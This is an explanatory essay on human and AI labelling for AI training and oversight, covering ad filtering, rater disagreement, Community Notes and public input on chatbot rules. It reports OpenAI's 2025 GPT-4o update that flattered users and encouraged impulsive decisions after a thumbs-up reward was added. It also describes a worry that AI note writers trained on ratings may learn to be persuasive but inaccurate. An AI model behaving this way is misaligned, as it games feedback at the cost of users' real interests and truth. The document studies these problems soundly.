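*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, which looks for ads that are offensive only in response to a particular search. An ad for a "night out dress" is harmless in itself, but not when shown to someone searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. The system handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day.

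People label only a tiny fraction of these pairs. A majority vote settles conflicts between raters, and Google keeps labels only from raters who do well on clear test cases. Experts then review labels that are probably wrong, including cases where an early model confidently classified an ad as harmless but the human label was different. This review catches some of the confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses, but only where an existing human label differs from the model's.

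A large Gemini model learns from the human labels, then labels billions more examples to train a small, fast model for everyday use. Another Gemini model judges the results. Kumar and colleagues compared its verdicts on a set of difficult cases with those of individual experts, and had a panel of policy experts settle the disagreements. The panel sided with the AI judge more often than with the individual experts, although the paper does not give the margin.

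In a live comparison with the previous filter, the new system cut the number of offensive pairs that users saw by more than 80%, as measured by the AI judge rather than by people. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a different design from the model that labelled the training data, to reduce the chance that both would share blind spots. That is a sensible precaution, but both are Gemini models and may still make many of the same mistakes. Having people judge a small random sample of pairs from the live test would have been a useful check.

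The comparison had a control group, which many company accounts lack. But it measured improvement over the old filter, and people who use or buy advertising would also want to know how often the new filter is wrong. The new filter blocks about one offer in 10,000, or roughly 10 million a day if that rate applies to all traffic. If 1% of those blocks were mistaken, it would block 100,000 harmless ads a day.

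Google's public reports on enforcement are even less informative. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* says AI helped staff act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, and freed experts for work that needs human judgement. Neither claim shows how many of the decisions were right or how well the experts used the time. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that some British and American advertisers had received mass rejections of their ads and could find nothing wrong with the ads. Companies also usually write about the projects that succeeded.

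### Repeated feedback in chatbot training

Chatbot developers have collected human feedback in repeated rounds for years. In 2022 Anthropic described retraining its reward models and chatbots about once a week on fresh human comparisons. In 2023 Meta collected weekly batches of comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot. These rounds form a feedback loop in which people judge answers from recent versions of the model.

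Training has since become more complicated. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, developers test many small training changes separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives several reward signals, based on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.

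The account also describes the checks OpenAI makes before release. The company runs automated tests and safety evaluations, and then an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Experienced staff who know the Model Spec well also spend time talking to each new model and report how it feels to use, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks".

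OpenAI does not disclose how much weight it gives each reward signal, or how much of the rating ordinary raters, experts and AI judges each do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its experts see the cases where their judgement would matter most. Most public information about how the checks work together comes from an occasion when they failed.

### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

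OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage.

According to that second account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately. The company called this an early assessment and published no tests showing how much each change contributed.

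Before the release, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

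The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. An answer that pleases people will earn a thumbs-up in training and a good result in the test. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. Users know best whether they enjoyed an answer, but they cannot tell from one conversation whether months of being agreed with will be good for them.

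The judgement of OpenAI's testers was valuable in this episode because it came from a different kind of evidence than the user ratings, and so could reveal a fault that the ratings rewarded. The episode does not establish that developers should trust their experts over their users, because OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about most releases, their unease about this one carried little information.

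OpenAI said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now stop a release even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test is favourable. The company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and would give more weight to the experts' sessions. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

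These changes make expert doubts a formal part of the release decision, which they were not in April. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object before it stops a release, or who decides when testers disagree.

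## Studies of the people who give the labels

OpenAI's testers and its users reacted differently to the same update. A developer choosing between two such groups needs to know how often they disagree, and the answer depends on the measure. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two people label the same way. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which Google used to compare its models with experts, corrects for this. The table shows invented verdicts by two raters on two sets of 100 comments.

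| | Balanced set | Mostly harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hateful | 45 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first rater says hateful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says hateful | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement is the same for both sets, but kappa is much lower for the second. Two people who each marked 10 comments as hateful at random would agree on about 82 of the 100, so these raters agreed on only about 8 more than expected by chance. Kappa gives a better idea of how they handle the difficult comments. Of the 15 comments that at least one rater marked as hateful, they agreed on only 5.

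The same thing happens in real data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists a set of English posts of which about 9% are hateful. All the raters of a post agreed in 75% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28. For a set of Igbo posts with a more even mix of labels, agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.73. When there are more than two raters, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends a related statistic, either Fleiss' kappa or, if some raters did not see every item, Krippendorff's alpha.

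None of these statistics measures accuracy. Raters who always chose the longer answer would have a perfect kappa. Kraus and Kroll retell an account of a television violence study whose researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had applied the definitions consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

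### Experts and crowdworkers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts with crowdworkers in MultiPref, the preference dataset that the HyPER researchers used to find the best mix of human and AI labels. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting a tie as a separate verdict.

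When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the "expert label" for half the collection depends on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore relied on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On these, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time (about 265 comparisons). The result was similar for a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the people who built it and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

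Chance could produce a difference as large as the 9.2% between two groups with the same views, so the figure may not reflect expertise. Suppose 80% of all raters, expert or not, would choose answer A over answer B. Two raters will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. If two such pairs are each unanimous, they will choose different answers in 11% of cases. To rule this out, Jha would have needed at least four experts per comparison, to compare one pair of experts with another. The figure is good evidence that a label depends on who happens to give it, but weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

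Much of this variation disappears in averages. Expert and crowd labels ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order, though this was partly luck. Jha estimates that changing the pool had a 28% chance of changing at least one chatbot's rank, and that the chance would be 86% with ten chatbots spread over the same range. Jha expects the variation to affect reward models and selection rules more than rankings, because they use individual labels, but did not test this. A reward model also averages over many labels, which should protect it from random reversals but not from consistent ones.

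Jha also sorted the comparisons by the difference in overall quality between the two chatbots. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched chatbots and on 51.4% of those between the least closely matched. Sending experts the comparisons between evenly matched chatbots would therefore have been no better at catching the crowd's mistakes than picking comparisons at random. The result is weaker evidence against selecting comparisons by a reward model's uncertainty about a particular pair of answers, because a strong chatbot and a weak one can still answer one question equally well. The percentages also include comparisons on which a pool was split, so the tie-breaking rule creates some of the disagreement.

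Jha also tested three AI judges, all open models, on a sample of 2,500 comparisons. In Jha's planned main analysis, which used the full sample, the judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 percentage points, though two of the three differences could have been zero. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points in the comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The lean towards the crowd is therefore small and uncertain, but all three judges showed it in both analyses. It may arise because these models learned from preferences supplied by crowdworkers, which Jha could not check.

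A developer who tests a judge against crowd labels may therefore get a slightly better result than one who tests it against expert labels. The threshold methods of Jung and colleagues and of Badshah and colleagues also guarantee agreement only with the kind of people who labelled the calibration cases. *Whose Gold?* has a single author and covers only two datasets with six chatbots in each. Few other datasets would allow the comparison, because most do not record who gave each label or lack labels from several people for the same item.

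### Where disagreement comes from

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. They may also disagree because the instructions are too vague and they interpret them differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each might apply that meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. A clearer question would resolve this disagreement, but people who understand a question in the same way may still want different things from a chatbot.

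*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 random examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets. It found that raters often split over how an answer was laid out, over personal taste in creative requests, and over whether the chatbot should have refused. They also disagreed about which of two refusals was better. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that study's estimate that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in the two datasets, and that pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases. The estimate for error depends on researchers' guesses about why raters disagreed, but carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause.

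The causes also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, points out that people with different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. A model could learn to predict this disagreement because it is systematic, unlike disagreement caused by accidental clicks.

Working conditions can lead labellers to hide disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. Several describe workers who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because the client may refuse to pay for labels that look wrong. Paying for agreement can therefore raise kappa while making the labels less informative. The review groups studies by theme and does not estimate how common the practice is, but the practice is a good reason to be suspicious of very high agreement on a contested subject.

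### Settling disagreement or keeping it

Kraus and Kroll argue that the right response depends on the task. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer and any disagreement is an error. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience, and the researcher should expect a spread of answers. Many tasks, such as saying what a blurred photograph shows, fall in between.

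Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study for every kind of task. After the pilot, researchers can look at each disagreement and ask whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it. Hakimi and colleagues did something similar when they replaced one question about hostility with two narrower ones. An expert later agreed with 88% of the crowd's majority verdicts. But Kraus and Kroll also warn against defining a vague concept in ever more detail. The researchers in the television study made this mistake, and their rules replaced the ordinary understanding of violence that they had set out to measure.

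Xu and colleagues argue that variation in human labels is valuable in itself, whether or not it makes a model more accurate, because it represents the range of people the system will affect. Munir and colleagues object that majority voting lets the largest group in the annotator pool overrule everyone else. Weighting annotators by their reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does, can make this worse because it treats a person who often disagrees with the others as inaccurate, even if that person is the only one who recognises an insult aimed at people like them.

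This argument is strong for labels about insults but weak for labels about drug doses, where keeping a wrong answer in the data out of respect for the person who gave it would help nobody. Most writers on both sides accept this. They disagree about the many cases in between, such as whether a chatbot's refusal was excessive, where one researcher may attribute conflicting labels to unclear instructions and another to differences in values.

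Developers can collect labels before resolving that argument. If they store each person's verdict, they can calculate a majority later, but they cannot recover individual verdicts from a majority alone. Storing the verdicts costs very little, although collecting several per case costs more. A system that must give one answer can also keep a record of the dissent. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions.

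### Whether people can be wrong about what they prefer

One argument for human oversight is that AI may overtake people on facts but not on human preferences, because people are right about those by definition. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who carried out the DeepMind fact-checking research, called people "definitionally accurate" about their preferences. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter named Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts and may even disagree with their own answer when asked whether it was a good one.

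Ghafouri and colleagues found that such answers can be unstable. They looked in two datasets for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once on a scale of 0 to 100. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). One person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version.

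They then looked at 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges very different scores. They attributed 25 of these to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. Few people, for example, have an opinion about the quality of "Hello". In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores. They looked only at cases with unstable scores, so the results do not show that most preference labels fail to reflect a real opinion.

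Changes in scores probably exaggerate how inconsistent preference labels are. A rater who gives two answers 90 and 60 one day and 70 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

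Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that unstable ratings bias the results instead of averaging out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. However, a person who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the scale, and removing inconsistent raters would then favour strict ones, whether or not they judge better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

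In reply to Charlie, Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word. They offered the weaker claim that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get from them. Charlie answered that an AI good enough at predicting people could predict what a committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that somebody would still have to check those predictions against real people, and keep checking because values change.

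The weaker claim fits the evidence better. It gives a reason to keep asking people, but not to treat each answer as correct. Developers can estimate how unstable the answers are by asking some people the same question twice, a few days apart. If people change their answers, the question may need better wording or more time for thought, and asking an expert may not help.

### Experts on a question without an answer key

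Expert opinion can be just as unstable on difficult questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge proposals that an AI model had written for safety experiments. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

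The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, about the rate expected by chance, and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not improve agreement. Agreement rose only for judgements that a researcher called strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, though the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. When the scores also had to differ by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, based on 19 comparisons.

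The researchers' conversations gave some indication of why they disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
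| It was unclear how far the proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Roughly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more time and a better briefing could reduce. The researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes for each. Disagreements over what to expect are harder to settle, because sometimes nobody will know who is right until someone runs the experiment. Disagreement over how much weight to give novelty is closer to a difference in values.

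Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from the clearest cases. It has 92 pairs of proposals, each with a gold label from one strongly confident researcher who had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, and the others were close to chance. The models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to.

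A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but expected a capable reasoning model to gain more from longer thinking than from a simulated discussion. Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, but other models did not improve consistently.

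The low scores could mean that the models have poor judgement, or that the labels reflect the tastes of ten people. TASTE cannot distinguish the two, because it measures agreement with researchers rather than how the proposed experiments would turn out.

The 77% also overstates how well experts would do in a feedback loop. TASTE keeps only the pairs where a researcher was sure and the scores were far apart. A selection rule based on uncertainty would tend to send experts the other pairs, where they agreed about as often as they would by chance.

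### Human labels that come from an AI

A crowdworker's label may come from a language model rather than from human judgement. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The group later found that measures to discourage language model use reduced but did not eliminate it.

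Those estimates are now old, and they concern writing, where AI saves the most effort. The share of preference labels that come from AI could be lower than the 2023 estimate, because choosing between two answers takes only one click. It could also be higher, because a worker paid by the task still has to read both answers before clicking, and today's chatbots can do that in seconds.

Such labels make an AI judge look better than it is. If workers and a judge are each right on 80% of comparisons and make independent errors, they will agree on 68%. If 40% of the workers' labels are really copies of that judge's verdicts, agreement rises to 81%, though neither the workers nor the judge has become more accurate. Copying from a different model would have a similar but smaller effect, since AI judges share many errors. Copying could also help explain why the judges in Jha's study leaned towards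 the crowd, although Jha did not test for it.

Developers sometimes create the same problem themselves. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from asking people for labels to asking them to check labels that a machine has suggested. People tend to confirm plausible suggestions, as the raters in the DeepMind experiment did when they saw the AI's verdict. The resulting labels are counted as human labels even though part of the judgement came from the machine.

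### Models that keep the dissent

The most direct way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train a model to predict each rater's label separately. Usually, one language model reads the text and feeds a small output layer for each rater. If the outputs for a new comment split evenly, that is some evidence that people would disagree about it. But many raters supply too few labels for the model to learn from. In GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled for emotion, 82 people contributed between 3 and about 4,800 labels each.

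Belay and colleagues pool the labels of like-minded raters. They calculate kappa for every pair of raters who labelled some of the same texts, group those who agree most into three or five clusters, and take the majority label within each cluster. A model then learns to predict every cluster's label, and a vote among the clusters gives the final answer. The method needs only an anonymous number for each rater, not their age, sex or politics.

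They tested this approach on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. For hate speech, the average macro-F1 score (out of 100) rose from 61.2 for a model trained on majority-vote labels to 73.9 for their best version. But some of the majority-vote models seem to have learned nothing. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, where 66% of posts are neutral, the majority-vote model scored 26.5, exactly what a model would score by calling every post neutral. The same is nearly true for English hate speech. Where the majority-vote model did learn something, the gains were often smaller, such as 1.4 points for Amharic hate speech, though they reached 9 points for Oromo.

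Belay and colleagues also measured success by how well the final vote matched the original majority labels, so their results are evidence that clusters can help a model predict the majority label. They do not show that the model represents the minority any better, which was the reason for keeping the dissenting labels.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose the make-up of a jury, for example half women and half men, or mostly people from the group that a comment attacks. The system picks raters who fit that description, predicts how each would label the comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

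This approach makes explicit whose views count, whereas under majority voting that depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. It also requires personal details about the raters and assumes that these details are related to their judgement. Munir and colleagues doubt that broad categories such as age and race capture what people know from experience. The jurors' votes are also predictions, based on labels the raters gave to other comments, and the simulated jurors cannot ask questions, hear arguments or change their minds.

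## Evidence from public voting and deliberation

Jury learning predicts how people would vote, but developers can also ask the public about contested questions directly. People who disagree about values may still agree on narrower questions, such as which facts a misleading post leaves out or how a chatbot should discuss a divisive subject.

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) is the largest running system for finding such agreement. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

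### How Community Notes looks for agreement

When the system began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group of like-minded volunteers could reach that share alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced this rule. It now counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

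predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is a general average, i_rater is how generously the rater tends to rate, and i_note is how helpful people find the note after accounting for viewpoint. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm learns every term from the ratings alone, with no data on how raters vote in elections. Even so, Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the raters' positions correspond closely to political left and right.

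X shows a note if i_note is at least 0.40, f_note is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and they belong to two camps at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale. One camp has 180 raters and the other has 20.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the larger camp | 171 of 180 (95%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
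| "Helpful" ratings in the smaller camp | 2 of 20 (10%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 86.5% | 85% |
| Viewpoint of the note (f_note) | 0.425 | 0 |
| The note's own term (i_note) | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| Shown under the old 84% rule | Yes | Yes |
| Shown under the current rule | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the formula must give 0.95 in one camp and 0.10 in the other. The midpoint is 0.525, and subtracting μ leaves 0.325 for the note's own term. The note fails even though it has more support overall, because the midpoint does not depend on the size of each camp. An ordinary reward model has no viewpoint term and would score the two notes almost equally.

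The algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises i_note five times as heavily as f_note, so it attributes support to viewpoint where possible. In this example, the penalties lower the two notes' own terms to about 0.30 and 0.58. The penalties matter most when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on i_note has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling it towards zero. A note whose ratings would otherwise justify a term of 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings before X will show it.

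### Effects and delays

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users outside the programme. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team used this survey to pick the algorithm, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. In a later survey, which included some notes that scored too low for display, the reduction was 26%.

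Notes also slow the spread of posts. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,074 posts from 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by 45.7% after they appeared but by only 11.4% over the post's whole life, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours for notes, while a post gets half of its reposts in about six hours.

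Volunteers and AI systems wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X showed 91,670 of them, or 11%. Many of the others failed because too few people had rated them, not for lack of agreement. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the support for five notes X has already shown. In a replay of past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had picked at random judged 86% of these additions helpful, compared with 91% for the notes X showed. However, five coordinated accounts could get 18% of the notes they targeted shown, up from 4%. Some of the delay in showing notes therefore comes from guarding against manipulation.

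Bertani and colleagues asked whether the switch to the new algorithm in February 2022 also changed how people rated. After the switch, raters divided less clearly into two opposing groups, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The algorithm also reached a decision on fewer notes than the majority rule did. Ten independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from after the change, but with a sample of 160 notes, the difference could be due to chance. Because other things changed on the platform at the same time, these results only suggest that rewarding agreement between opposing groups makes people rate in a less partisan way.

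### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, but only people may rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts in the first seven months. These accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes, and raters approved 18% of the AI-written notes, more than double the rate for human-written ones. The news site Indicator reported that in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed.

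The largest of them is X's own Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but used only 22% of the ratings. To use fewer ratings, the system has one model predict which posts are likely to get an approved note and others reject weak drafts, which are written by two versions of the Grok language model. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if approval looks unlikely.

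The Community Writer sends people the notes they will probably approve, which is almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling. This is sensible if the aim is to publish as many good notes as possible, but the ratings are less useful for finding where the system is wrong than ratings of notes whose approval is uncertain would be.

In a field test by Li and Bakker, raters across the political spectrum preferred AI-written notes to human ones, although the advantage was smaller on the right. X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human notes), partly because they arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker kept only the raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

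All of these results measure what raters find helpful, not what is true. Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal that X staff co-wrote, that AI systems trained to win good ratings might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Part of the Community Writer now has this incentive because it is trained on what raters found helpful in the past. Raters do catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note saying that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and raters kept it from appearing.

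Miller and colleagues cite the best evidence on accuracy, a medical study that found 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The study predates the AI writers, so the figure may no longer hold. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters spot errors, for example by having one AI argue against a note while another defends it.

More human involvement in writing notes has not solved the shortage of raters. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. X still showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a major reason seemed to be that they received too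 few ratings.

### Public votes on how a chatbot should behave

Community Notes works on one post at a time. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, instead asked about 1,000 American adults which general principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

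Participants agreed on most statements. The organisers left out a few that divided the groups, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. About half the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own principles. The public's list put more weight on balanced information and on the needs of people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own, with an AI judge applying the principles in each case. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The project showed that a company could train a model on principles chosen by public vote, but it was a single exercise in one country. Anthropic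 later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

People could agree because they were voting on how the chatbot should behave, not on the disputed questions. People who disagree about eating meat can still support a principle that favours balanced information. A chatbot trained on that principle would set out both positions without anyone having to settle whether eating meat is wrong.

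OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank specific answers instead of general principles. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

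The 80% figure is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec. It depends on how one model interpreted a document that leaves much unspecified, and that model had itself been trained on human preferences.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by an AI system and some by a researcher. Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, and others altered a principle. The public's role was advisory, and the company decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject. Its reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

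*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from January 2026, looked at the reasons behind the rankings. It includes about 15,000 criteria that the same participants rated or wrote for 986 questions. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another was that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. The full collection includes both criteria. A shorter version, with up to four popular and compatible criteria per question, includes only the first.

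The researchers tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and results were similar for original and new participants. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they are a fair guide to average opinion but a weak one to what any particular person wants. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in this kind of public input.

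### An AI mediator

Ranking and voting leave people little chance to hear each other's reasons. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in small groups:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a range of statements that the whole group might endorse.
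3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. People rank the selected drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes a new set in response.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

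The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiments do not show that the system is better than a professional mediator. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that participants could not build empathy by explaining their feelings to each other. The researchers noted that the system does not check facts, so a group could unite around a false claim. Xu and colleagues nevertheless see such mediation as a way to reach a single statement without discarding the different views behind it.

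### Blandness, samples and minorities

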